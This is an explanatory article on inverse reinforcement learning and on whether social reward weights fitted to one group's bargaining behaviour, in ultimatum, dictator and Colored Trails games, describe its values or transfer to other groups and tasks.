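# Inferring reward weights from the behaviour of different groups, and whether the weights transfer

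## What it means to fit weights to behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, such as 1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to computer science in 2000. Economists had been estimating preferences from choices since the 1970s, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with very similar mathematics.

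Engineers mostly use IRL when a reward is hard to write by hand. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, trained on 110 million trips. Researchers can also apply IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of social values, such as a person's own gain, another person's gain and equality. The weights then seem to describe what the person cares about. A researcher can estimate them separately for people from two countries, then compare the two sets or use one country's weights to predict choices made by people from the other. The value of such a comparison depends on whether the weights reproduce the behaviour, whether different weights would also reproduce it, and whether the weights predict any behaviour, by the same people or others, outside the data used to estimate them.

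### States, actions, features and reward

A *state* is the situation a person faces, and an *action* is one of the options available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In tasks with several steps, an action also affects which state comes next, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A task described this way is called a Markov decision process. A *demonstration* is a recorded choice, or sequence of choices, used as evidence of what the person values.

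A *feature* is a measurable aspect of an outcome or situation. Most of the work on groups assumes that the reward is linear in the features:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

The *reward weights* $w_1, \dots, w_k$ determine how much each feature counts. A person avoids a feature with a negative weight and is indifferent to one with a zero weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used fifteen features for highway driving, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest other car. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, studied how two people divide money and built their features from each player's gain, the ratio of the two gains, and the smaller gain.

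A linear reward is less restrictive than it seems, because a feature can itself be a complicated quantity. Abbeel and Ng point out that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a linear reward can represent any reward. But the weights would then be useless as a summary of anyone's values. Weights are readable only if the list of features is short, and the researcher picks the list. If people care about something missing from it, such as their reputation, the fitting procedure will attribute that concern to whichever listed feature is correlated with it.

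For example, a person chooses between keeping 8 of ten coins and giving 2 to another player, or splitting them 5 each. Suppose the person puts a weight of 0.7 on their own gain and 0.3 on the other player's.

$$R(8,2) = 0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.2$$

$$R(5,5) = 0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 5 = 5.0$$

The equal split has a reward 1.2 lower. Someone who always took the option with the higher reward would never choose it, but real people are less consistent. Suppose people pick the equal split 23 times in 100 such choices. A fitting method has to find weights that account for those 23 choices as well as the other 77.

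### Matching average features

Abbeel and Ng's answer is to match averages. In the 100 choices, the demonstrator's own gain averages 7.31 coins (77 eights and 23 fives) and the other player's gain averages 2.69. In a longer task, the quantity to match is the expected discounted sum of each feature. Abbeel and Ng call these sums the *feature expectations* and write them as $\mu$. Since the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is $w \cdot \mu$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any weights. If their feature expectations differ by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, their values differ by at most $\epsilon$ for any weight vector of length one or less. By matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, an imitator can therefore do as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own weights without learning those weights.

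The algorithm alternates between guessing weights and solving for behaviour:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

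The final product is a mixture: a weighted coin toss at the start decides which policy in the collection to follow.

On the ten coins this takes one round. Suppose the algorithm starts from "always take 8", which gives averages of 8 and 2. The demonstrator keeps less and gives the other player more, so step 2 returns weights of about −0.71 on own gain and +0.71 on the other's. The best policy for those weights is "always split equally". Following it 23% of the time, and the first policy otherwise, gives averages of 7.31 and 2.69, exactly matching the demonstrator's. Had the algorithm started from "always split equally", the weights would have had the opposite signs, but the final mixture would have been the same. The weights are therefore useless for describing what the demonstrator values, even though the imitation is perfect. Abbeel and Ng guarantee only performance, and say that the algorithm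 need not recover the true reward.

In richer settings the weights can still be informative. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style the driver went off-road on the right but swerved back to hit cars in the right lane. In another the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. Both demonstrations had the same collision score, 0.06. The fitted weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first style, the largest of the weights that Abbeel and Ng print for it. For the second style it was 0.009, while the weight on being in the middle lane was 0.81. The weights distinguished seeking collisions from merely failing to avoid them, which a count of collisions could not do. This makes IRL attractive for studying groups, because two populations might share money equally often for different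 reasons.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts a "control culture", where the goal is a policy that works, with an "inference culture", where the goal is to learn the preferences behind it. Feature matching belongs to the control culture and comes with no guarantee that its weights are suitable for comparing two countries, which is a question of inference.

### Maximum entropy and the logistic choice rule

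Matching averages leaves a loose end, because many different mixtures of policies can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the matter with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, they take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

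$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

Here $f(\text{path})$ is the total of each feature along the path, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and probability rises exponentially with reward.

Fitting the weights means making the demonstrations as probable as possible under this formula. The weight on a feature rises if the demonstrations contain more of it than the model predicts, and falls if they contain less. With both weights at zero, the model predicts the equal split half the time, which gives averages of 6.5 and 3.5 coins. The demonstrator's averages are 7.31 and 2.69, so the weight on own gain rises and the other weight falls. The adjustments stop when the model's averages match the demonstrator's, which happens when the first weight exceeds the second by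 about 0.4. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this, and so do 0.2 and −0.2.

For a single choice the formula becomes the *logistic choice rule*, usually with one more number in it:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ is *choice consistency*, that is, how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. With $\beta = 1$, the equal split has probability

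$$P(5,5) = \frac{e^{5.0}}{e^{5.0} + e^{6.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + 3.32} \approx 0.23$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random and the figure is 0.5. At $\beta = 2$ it is 0.08, and it approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. The literature also uses the inverse of $\beta$, called the temperature. Rawat and Rust write this inverse as $\sigma$ and use $\beta$ for the discount factor, which can confuse readers who move between the two fields.

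Economists and IRL researchers often interpret the randomness differently. Economists usually assume that a person always picks the best option, but that its value includes a private component the observer cannot see. Much of the IRL literature assumes that the person or agent prefers varied behaviour for its own sake, and represents this preference as a bonus for entropy. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about how the private component varies, both interpretations lead to the same formula. An observer therefore cannot tell from choice frequencies whether a person who splits equally 23% of the time is wavering or has an unrecorded reason on those occasions. If the 100 choices come from 100 people, it is also possible that 23 of them always split equally and the rest never do.

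In tasks with several steps, researchers replace the immediate reward $R(a)$ with the current reward plus the expected discounted future reward. The predicted probabilities then depend on where they apply the logistic rule. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the rule at each junction, and scores each turn by the best route beyond it, gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each.

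The two models were compared on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road type and number of turns. The path-based model's most likely route covered 78.8% of the distance the drivers drove. The junction-based model reached 77.3%, and a simple rule of taking the fastest road reached 72.4%. These gaps are modest, and the two models are the same for a one-step choice.

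### Choosing between two answers

Much of the data on human values now comes from people who read two answers to the same question, often from a chatbot, and mark the better one. This is the smallest case of the same problem. The question is the state, the two answers are the actions, and the episode ends after one choice, so there is no later reward to discount. Features might be an answer's accuracy or its politeness. Dividing the top and bottom of the logistic rule by $e^{\beta R(A)}$ gives the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

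$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

If $A$ is the equal split and $B$ is the 8–2 split, the formula again gives 0.23. It depends only on the difference in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of both answers changes nothing. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the person found both answers excellent or both dreadful.

### Measuring the distance between predicted and observed choices

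To judge a prediction, a researcher needs a measure of how far the predicted choices lie from the real ones. The ultimatum-game work of Nouri and colleagues uses *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For an observed distribution $P$ and a predicted distribution $Q$ over the same options,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

Identical distributions give zero, and larger values mean a worse match. Suppose that 40% of a second group choose the equal split, where the weights 0.7 and 0.3 predict 23%. Then

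$$D = 0.40 \log_2 \frac{0.40}{0.23} + 0.60 \log_2 \frac{0.60}{0.77} \approx 0.319 - 0.216 = 0.103 \text{ bits}$$

The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives 0.094. Nouri and colleagues compute it in both directions and take the average, which here is about 0.098.

No threshold separates a good value from a bad one. Through sampling error alone, a sample of twenty people making this choice will differ from the group they came from by roughly 0.04 bits on average, so a value of 0.1 from a small sample is weak evidence of anything. The measure also ignores how similar two options are. If a model predicts that everyone offers 50 out of 100, an offer of 40 and an offer of zero both make the divergence infinite, because the model gave each of them zero probability.

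### New people, another group, another task

Suppose a researcher fits weights to the choices of 100 students in one city. The researcher can then test the weights by predicting the choices of other students in the same city, of people in another country (*transfer across groups*), or of the same students in a different situation (*transfer across tasks*). For instance, suppose a person puts a weight of 0.7 on their own coins and 0.3 on another person's. If they can either keep 6 coins and give 4 or split the coins 5 each, they should choose the equal split with probability $1/(1 + e^{0.4})$, or about 0.40.

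Reproducing the original 100 choices is none of these. Rawat and Rust show why by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of how often people chose it. With $\beta = 1$, this reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly. For the ten coins, it assigns −0.26 to the 8–2 split and −1.47 to the equal one, which gives the observed 23% for the equal split. But it contains no information about coins, so it can't predict how people would choose between a 6–4 split and an equal one. A good fit is less trivial when the reward depends on a short list of features. If two weights account for choices among fifty different splits, the features have captured some regularity; otherwise the model is wrong. Even when the fit is good, the weights also reflect whatever was accidental about those 100 students.

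The error in predicting new people from the same group is the baseline for judging the error in predicting another group. If one country's weights miss the choices of new people from that country by 0.09 bits and those of people from another country by 0.10, little of the second error can be attributed to a cultural difference. Studies do not always include this baseline. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, held back 80% of the usable trips to test their model, but they divided the data by trip and not by driver. Their result shows that the weights predict new journeys by the same 25 people, to new destinations in the same city, but not how well the weights would predict other drivers' journeys.

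The main reason to infer a reward is to transfer it across tasks. A record of what people did is useless in situations it does not cover, whereas a reward describes their aim separately from the circumstances. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that one can therefore put the reward into a new environment and compute the behaviour that would follow. Economists rely on this to forecast the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market whose builders estimated buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then calculated what people would do under lower taxes. They could not read this directly from past behaviour because Denmark's tax had varied too little.

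The accuracy of such a forecast depends on the inferred reward. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can lead to identical behaviour in one environment and to different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. A researcher who has observed behaviour only in the first environment cannot tell from the fit which of the two rewards produced it.

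## The view that groups share values but weigh them differently

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. Average offers vary widely between societies, from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, Indonesia, in the experiments that Nouri and colleagues draw on. Nouri and colleagues consider three explanations. Some cultures might be better at getting what they want, though this is hard to believe in so simple a game. People might want the same things but expect different behaviour from each other. Or they might want different things.

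In the most developed version of the last explanation, people everywhere value their own gain, other people's gain and fairness, but groups differ in how much of one they will give up for another.

### The case for shared values

If everyone cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer and proposers would offer almost nothing. No society in these experiments has an average close to that. Selfish proposers might still offer more because they fear refusal, but the *dictator game* removes this motive by giving the second player no say. Nouri and Traum (2013), in *Prediction of Game Behavior Based on Culture Factors*, ran it online with 107 people from the United States and 107 from India. The Americans gave away 39.81 points out of 100 on average and the Indians 37.75. The stakes were tiny (ten points were worth five cents), so giving cost little, but people in both countries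 gave points away even though the other player could not refuse.

Reward weights express this idea as exchange rates. A person with a weight of 0.7 on their own coins and 0.3 on another player's should give up one coin only if the other player gains more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 coins. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is 1.5. Suppose these two pairs of weights describe two groups, both with a choice consistency of 1. If members choose between keeping 8 of 10 coins and splitting them equally, the first group splits equally 23% of the time and the second 35%.

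Now suppose members of both groups can pay one coin to give another player two. This choice can be predicted from the weights but not from the recorded splits alone. Paying changes the reward by $-0.7 + 2 \times 0.3 = -0.1$ in the first group and by $-0.6 + 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ in the second, so the first group should pay about 48% of the time and the second about 55%. If the view is right, a few numbers are enough to summarise a group, compare it with another and predict its choices in situations nobody has observed.

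### Setting the weights by hand

Nouri and colleagues built the *multi-attribute relational value* (MARV) model to give virtual characters culturally specific behaviour. Its metrics include:

- a character's own gain and the other player's gain
- the total and the average gain
- relative gain, such as own gain divided by the other's
- the smallest gain anyone receives, which the philosopher John Rawls wanted a just society to maximise
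- uncertainty about the outcome, and the worst case for each of the other metrics

Most of these relate several people's gains to each other, hence "relational". The researcher also picks a target and a scale for each metric. The best ratio of own gain to average gain might be as high as possible for a selfish character, 1 for a fair one, and below 1 for someone under a vow of poverty. The character then adds everything up and takes the option with the highest total:

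$$\text{Value}(c) = \sum_j W_j V_j(c)$$

Here $V_j(c)$ is the score of option $c$ on metric $j$, and $W_j$ is the weight on that metric.

For the ultimatum game, Nouri and colleagues kept four metrics: a player's own gain, the other player's gain, the ratio between them, and the smaller of the two gains. They based the weights on the country scores of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who rated countries on dimensions such as individualism, acceptance of unequal power ("power distance") and competitiveness ("masculinity"). They labelled each country high or low on each dimension and gave every label a set of weights, using only the numbers 1, 2 and 4. High individualism, for instance, became (2, 1, 1, 1), and low individualism became (2, 2, 1, 4) when the other player belonged to the same group. A fourth dimension, avoidance of uncertainty, determined how the proposer dealt with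 the risk of refusal.

The model multiplies the weights across dimensions, which greatly magnifies the effect of these choices. For a proposer who is more powerful than the responder, in a culture with low power distance, the final weights are (16, 1, 8, 2) if the culture is also individualist and competitive, so own gain counts eight times as much as the smaller gain. If the culture is neither, and the two players belong to the same group, the weights are (8, 4, 2, 32), so own gain counts a quarter as much as the smaller gain. Writing a 2 instead of a 4 in one place would halve a final weight, and Hofstede's scores don't determine which number is right.

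Nouri and colleagues compared the resulting offers with published averages from nine countries, out of a sum of $100:

| Country | Model's mean offer | People's mean offer |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 33.13 | 39.21 |
| Chile | 33.13 | 34.00 |
| Ecuador | 33.13 | 34.50 |
| Germany | 36.88 | 36.70 |
| Israel | 21.66 | 41.71 |
| Japan | 32.50 | 44.73 |
| Spain | 28.75 | 26.66 |
| Sweden | 33.13 | 35.33 |
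| United States | 41.88 | 42.25 |

They call the results encouraging, with Israel and Japan as exceptions, but the errors for those two countries are severe. The model's offer for Israel is about half the real one and lower than the average offer in any society in the experiments they cite. For Japan, the model predicts that responders refuse 1% of offers, but people refused 19.3%. Across all nine countries, the model's offers are off by $5.05 on average, which is worse than the $4.70 error from guessing $40 for every country. The correlation between predicted and actual offers is only about 0.13. It rises to 0.85 without Israel and Japan, but nobody could have known in advance which two countries to leave out.

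This is a failure of deriving weights from Hofstede's scores, and the shared-values view could still be right. Nouri and Traum describe the choice of weights in an earlier version of the model as "somewhat ad hoc", and their online experiment gives a reason to distrust the scores themselves. In it, 416 people, half from each country, filled in Hofstede's questionnaire before making an offer in one of the two games. Their scores on his dimensions had no linear correlation with their offers.

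After the offer, the players also rated how important eight considerations had been to them, such as getting many points or having the same number as the other player. A classifier using these ratings predicted 52.9% of offers in the dictator game correctly, against 39.6% for one using the Hofstede scores and 38% for always guessing an equal split. In the ultimatum game, the ratings did only slightly better than the constant guess, at 54.9% against 51%. Some of the success in the dictator game may be hindsight, since a person who has just given away half the points has a reason to say that equality matters. Nouri and colleagues later dropped the hand-set weights and used IRL to learn weights from recorded play.

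### Learning the weights from play

A decade earlier, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, had fitted social weights to people's decisions and used them against new opponents. They assumed that everyone considers the same social factors but weighs them differently. Their game, Colored Trails, takes place on a small board of coloured squares. A player needs a tile of the right colour to enter each square, earns 100 points for reaching a goal, keeps 5 points for every unused tile and loses 10 for every square still to go. One player proposes a trade of tiles, and the other accepts or refuses. A trade can make both players better off, so a player can help the other without giving anything up, unlike when two people divide a fixed sum.

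The reward for accepting a trade is a weighted sum of four features:

- own benefit: the responder's score with the trade minus their score without it
- joint benefit: the same difference for both players together
- final lead: the responder's final score minus the proposer's
- trade lead: how much more the responder gains from the trade than the proposer does

A logistic rule turns this reward into a probability of accepting. Three offers from the experiment show how the features separate:

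| Scores without trade (proposer, responder) | Scores with trade | Own benefit | Joint benefit | Final lead | Trade lead | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 170 | 70, 150 | −20 | +5 | +80 | −45 | accepted |
| 75, 150 | 170, 170 | +20 | +115 | 0 | −75 | accepted |
| 75, 150 | 180, 155 | +5 | +110 | −25 | −100 | refused |

In the first row, the responder gave up 20 points so that a much poorer player could gain 25. In the last row, the responder gave up 5 points, which denied the proposer 105. Self-interest doesn't explain either reply, but a responder who cares about the final lead could make both.

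Gal and colleagues collected 192 games from 32 people. They allowed for several types of responder, each with its own weights, and fitted the model by alternating between estimating the probability that each decision came from each type and estimating the weights that best explained the decisions attributed to each type. Two types were enough, and both put their largest weight on joint benefit (5.13 and 4.95). One type gave weight to the final lead and hardly any to the trade lead, while the other did the reverse.

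The test used ten new people and new boards. A computer proposer used the fitted weights to estimate how likely the responder was to accept each trade, then proposed the trade with the highest expected score for itself. Over 21 games it earned 2,880 points. Human proposers facing the same boards and responders earned 2,440. A program that proposed the game-theoretic equilibrium, which gives the responder as little as a selfish person would accept, earned 2,100. The advantage of the proposer with fitted weights was significant at the 5% level over the equilibrium program, but only at the 10% level over people.

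This is good evidence that weights fitted to some people can predict others in the same game. It is weaker evidence about what those people value, because all four features are sums and differences of the same four scores. A logistic rule fitted to the raw scores, with no social interpretation, would have matched the original decisions at least as well. Joint benefit and trade lead also add up to twice the own benefit, so when the features are measured in points, raising the weights on both by 1 and lowering the weight on own benefit by 2 leaves every reward unchanged. (Gal and colleagues rescaled the features before fitting, which can add a constant to every reward.) Because the features overlap this much, descriptions of people based on their weights are unreliable. For example, when Gal and colleagues fitted a single type, they described it as a competitive person who would hurt the other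 player to do better, even though it had a weight of 5.42 on joint benefit.

Gal and colleagues expected the weights to apply directly to other games where the same preferences matter, but they did not test this or compare cultures.

### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Two people may disagree about whether a short drive through a congested city is better than a longer one on a motorway. They may differ on what counts as sustainable, or on how much they care about sustainability. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) models these two kinds of disagreement separately. The *grounding* assigns every option a score on every value. The *value system* is a person's overall ranking of the options, which the model represents by weighting those scores.

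In their example, the city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (its travel time) and −2.0 on sustainability (its fuel use). The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets

$$2(-1.8) + (-2.0) = -5.6 \quad \text{for the city}$$

$$2(-2.1) + (-1.2) = -5.4 \quad \text{for the motorway}$$

and takes the motorway, although the city route is better on the value with the larger weight. The weights also depend on units. If the researcher measured fuel in units half as large, every sustainability score would double. The weight on sustainability would then have to halve to describe the same driver, and efficiency would have four times its weight instead of twice.

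To handle sequences of actions, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which each action earns a list of rewards, one for each value. The grounding consists of these reward functions, and everyone shares it. A particular agent $j$ pursues the weighted sum

$$R_j(s,a) = w_1 R_{v_1}(s,a) + \dots + w_m R_{v_m}(s,a)$$

where $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ is how far action $a$ in state $s$ promotes value $v_i$. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

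The method learns the grounding first. For one value at a time, it takes pairs of action sequences together with a number between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one promotes that value. The numbers are needed because stretching the sustainability scale leaves every ranking by sustainability unchanged but changes how much a weight of 0.33 on it counts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use the Bradley-Terry formula, which usually gives the probability of a preference, to measure how much better one sequence is than another. They prove that a perfect fit then recovers the score of each compared sequence up to a constant, which cannot affect any comparison. People would find such precise judgements hard to give, so the researchers suggest approximating them with ratings on a scale. The method then holds the grounding fixed and uses maximum entropy IRL to find each agent's weights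 from its behaviour.

They tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting task, the values were professionalism, which includes waiting for proper equipment, and proximity, which means saving people whatever the risk. The method recovered the weights of six different agents to within 0.002, even with a learned grounding that contained some errors.

The other task was route choice on part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights led to exactly the same routes as the true ones for all ten agents, apart from ties. But the weights themselves were sometimes far off. An agent with no concern for sustainability had true weights of (0, 0.33, 0.67), and the method returned (0.148, 0.405, 0.447). The table gives the average scores of sampled routes for this agent, for its learned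 copy, and for another agent that weighed all three values equally:

| Weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0, 0.33, 0.67 | −6.798 | −8.991 | −4.819 |
| Learned: 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.795 | −8.858 | −4.817 |
| Another agent: 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −6.796 | −8.993 | −4.819 |

The small gap in comfort comes from random starting points and ties between routes. The first and last rows matter most for comparing groups. An agent that ignores sustainability and one that gives it a third of the total weight took routes with almost identical scores, because roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel. If these agents were drivers from two countries, a researcher watching them could not reliably tell which country's drivers cared about sustainability.

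The error matters outside the observed routes. The learned weights agreed with the true preferences on 95% of random pairs of routes, the lowest figure among the ten agents. Many of these routes were poor ones that no agent would take.

The experiments also had unusually favourable conditions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted the weights to the agents' exact policies, whereas a study of people would have only a limited sample of trips. Every simulated agent also had the shared grounding and fixed weights that the method assumes. The results therefore show how well the method works if the view is true, but not whether it is true of people.

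### What the view has to assume

Comparing two groups' weights makes sense only if one list of features covers what both groups care about. Nouri and colleagues suspect that their list lacks something important for at least some cultures. Gal and colleagues planned to add regret at accepting a trade when a better one was possible. If a missing concern is strong in one country and weak in another, the fitted weights will differ even if the two countries value every listed feature equally.

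The view is most vulnerable in requiring the groups to agree on the grounding as well. Fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the work. Nouri and colleagues cite a study by Buchan, Croson and Johnson (1999) of students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo. The American students thought it fair for the more powerful party to take the larger share, while the Japanese students thought that party should take the smaller one. Suppose both groups care equally about fairness, and a researcher defines it as an equal split. A powerful American who keeps 60% and a powerful Japanese player who keeps 40% are each doing what they consider fair, but the fitted weights will make the American look greedier. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a common grounding may fail in multicultural societies, where comparing weights would be most useful. MARV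 can represent such a difference by giving each culture its own target for a metric, but the cultures would then differ in more than their weights.

Finally, the view requires people to trade values off linearly, at the same exchange rate at every point. A person who will never accept less than 20, whatever the other player stands to gain, has no such rate. Some features let the rate change at a particular point, as the smaller gain does at the equal split. Even so, if a MARV proposer is sure of acceptance and each of the four metrics enters as a plain amount with a positive weight, the best offer is always everything, half or nothing. With the same metrics and weights, an offer of 30 or 40 can be best only because the responder might refuse a lower one. So even in a model designed to explain offers by values, the size of an offer depends partly on what the proposer expects the responder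 to do.

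## The view that circumstances and expectations explain the difference

Nouri and colleagues use driving to explain how countries can behave differently while wanting the same things. People in Japan and the UK drive on the left, while people in the United States and most of Europe drive on the right. Drivers everywhere want to arrive quickly and safely, and the best way to do so is to use the same side as everyone else. A driver from Tokyo who rents a car in Los Angeles switches to the right, but their values stay the same.

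Suppose a researcher applied IRL to driving in both countries, with a feature for being on the left side of the road but none for oncoming traffic. The fitted weight on that feature would be large and positive for Japan, and large and negative for the United States. Both sets of weights would reproduce the observed driving perfectly. But the Japanese weights would also predict that the visitor to Los Angeles drives on the left, into oncoming traffic.

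On this view, circumstances and expectations explain many differences in how groups bargain. The groups may have the same goals but expect different responses, follow different conventions or see the task as a different kind of situation.

### The same goals in different equilibria

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Everyone driving on the left is one example, and everyone driving on the right is another.

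The ultimatum game has many equilibria, even if both players care only about money. Suppose responders in one town refuse every offer below 40 out of 100. A proposer who knows this does best by offering exactly 40. The responders have no reason to change their threshold, because they lose no money by it as long as every offer meets it. The same holds for a threshold of 20 or 55, so two towns of identical, selfish people could settle on very different offers.

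The weak point is the threat to refuse. If a proposer offers 20 anyway, a selfish responder who will never meet the proposer again takes it, because the alternative is nothing. But people in a town deal with each other repeatedly. If refusing 30 today persuades later proposers to offer 50, the refusal costs 30 once and gains 20 in each later deal, so two later deals more than recover the loss. According to the equilibrium account, repeated dealing leads each community to its own convention, and people carry those habits into the laboratory. Members of different communities deal with each other too rarely for their conventions to converge.

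A computer program illustrates this view unusually clearly, because its designers know that its goals did not change. *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures* (Gal, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) describes a program built to play a repeated version of Colored Trails with students in the United States and Lebanon. Agreements were not binding, so after agreeing on a trade, each player decided separately what to hand over. The program started with no data about either country and kept running estimates of how helpful and reliable its partner was.

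The American players were often unreliable. The program came to make offers that favoured itself, and was slightly less reliable than they were. The Lebanese players were significantly more reliable, so it made offers that favoured them and was slightly more reliable than they were. The program followed the same decision rules in both countries, but an observer would have taken it for a selfish player in one and a generous player in the other. Its offers to the Lebanese players were partly a mistake, because it overestimated how reliable they were, and they took advantage of this. The experiment does not explain why the students themselves differed.

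### Mistaking caution for generosity

The same error can arise in a single ultimatum game. Suppose proposers in two populations care only about their own money. Each has 100 to divide and can offer 50, 40 or 30.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance in A | Expected earnings in A | Chance of acceptance in B | Expected earnings in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
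| 40 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 | 0.7 | 42 |
| 30 | 70 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.4 | 28 |

The best offer is 40 in A and 50 in B. Now suppose an analyst sees that B's proposers offer 50 but assumes that A's acceptance rates hold everywhere. The analyst takes the proposer's reward to be their own money plus $w$ times the responder's money. With A's rates, an offer of 50 gives each player 50, while an offer of 40 gives the proposer 54 and the responder $0.9 \times 40 = 36$ on average. Offering 50 is then best only if

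$$50 + 50w \geq 54 + 36w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \geq \frac{4}{14} \approx 0.29$$

The analyst concludes that B's proposers value a coin for the responder at least 0.29 times as much as a coin for themselves, although the true figure is zero.

This mistake would lead the analyst to wrong predictions in other tasks, though further offers in B would still match the analyst's predictions. If B's proposers could pay 1 coin to give a stranger 4, the analyst would expect them to pay, since $4 \times 0.29$ is more than 1, but they would keep the coin. If they moved to A and learned how people there respond, they would lower their offers to 40, while the analyst would still expect 50.

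Using B's own acceptance rates corrects the mistake but only loosely constrains the weights. An offer of 50 in B is then the best choice for any $w$ above about −0.36, so a selfish proposer, a kind one and a mildly spiteful one would all make it. An offer of 40 in A fits any $w$ between about −0.90 and 0.29. These ranges overlap, so the two populations may have the same weights or different ones.

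### Offers and refusals around the world

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991), in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, ran the ultimatum game and a market game with more than two players in four countries. The market game served as a check, because any distortion from the translation, the currency or the local experimenter should have appeared in both games. Market outcomes converged to the equilibrium everywhere, with no differences between countries that affected earnings. In the ultimatum game, however, offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel, and a substantial share of bargains failed.

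The refusals are more informative than the offers. If the Israeli players had simply been tougher, low offers would have met tough responders and more bargains would have failed. Instead, the countries with lower offers did not have more refusals, because responders there accepted low offers more readily. Roth and colleagues concluded that the countries differed in what people considered a reasonable offer and not in how aggressive they were. The equilibrium account explains this pattern well, since proposers in each country seem to have offered roughly what local responders would tolerate. It is also compatible with a difference in values, if people in the four countries disagree about what is fair. (Nouri and colleagues later applied IRL to data from these countries.)

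These may not have been differences between countries. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, point out that such studies usually sample one city per country, so nobody knows whether Pittsburgh differs more from Jerusalem than from New York. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but Buchan, Croson and Johnson found the opposite. Okada and Riedl found no difference between Vienna and Kyoto.

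Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40.4% on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but responses did. For a given offer, Asian responders refused more often than American ones. Responders in the eastern United States also refused more often than those in the west, which counts against treating a country as a single culture.

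Neither view predicts this combination. If proposers knew the local responders and cared only about money, offers should have been higher where refusals were more common. However, the test was coarse, because each experiment counted as one data point and "Asia" combined Japan, Indonesia, Mongolia and Papua New Guinea.

Oosterbeek and colleagues also tested whether national traits explained the results. Hofstede's scores for individualism and power distance did not, and neither did trust, attitudes to competition, average income or income inequality. Offers were lower in countries with more respect for authority, but with seven traits and two outcomes, chance alone would produce about one such result.

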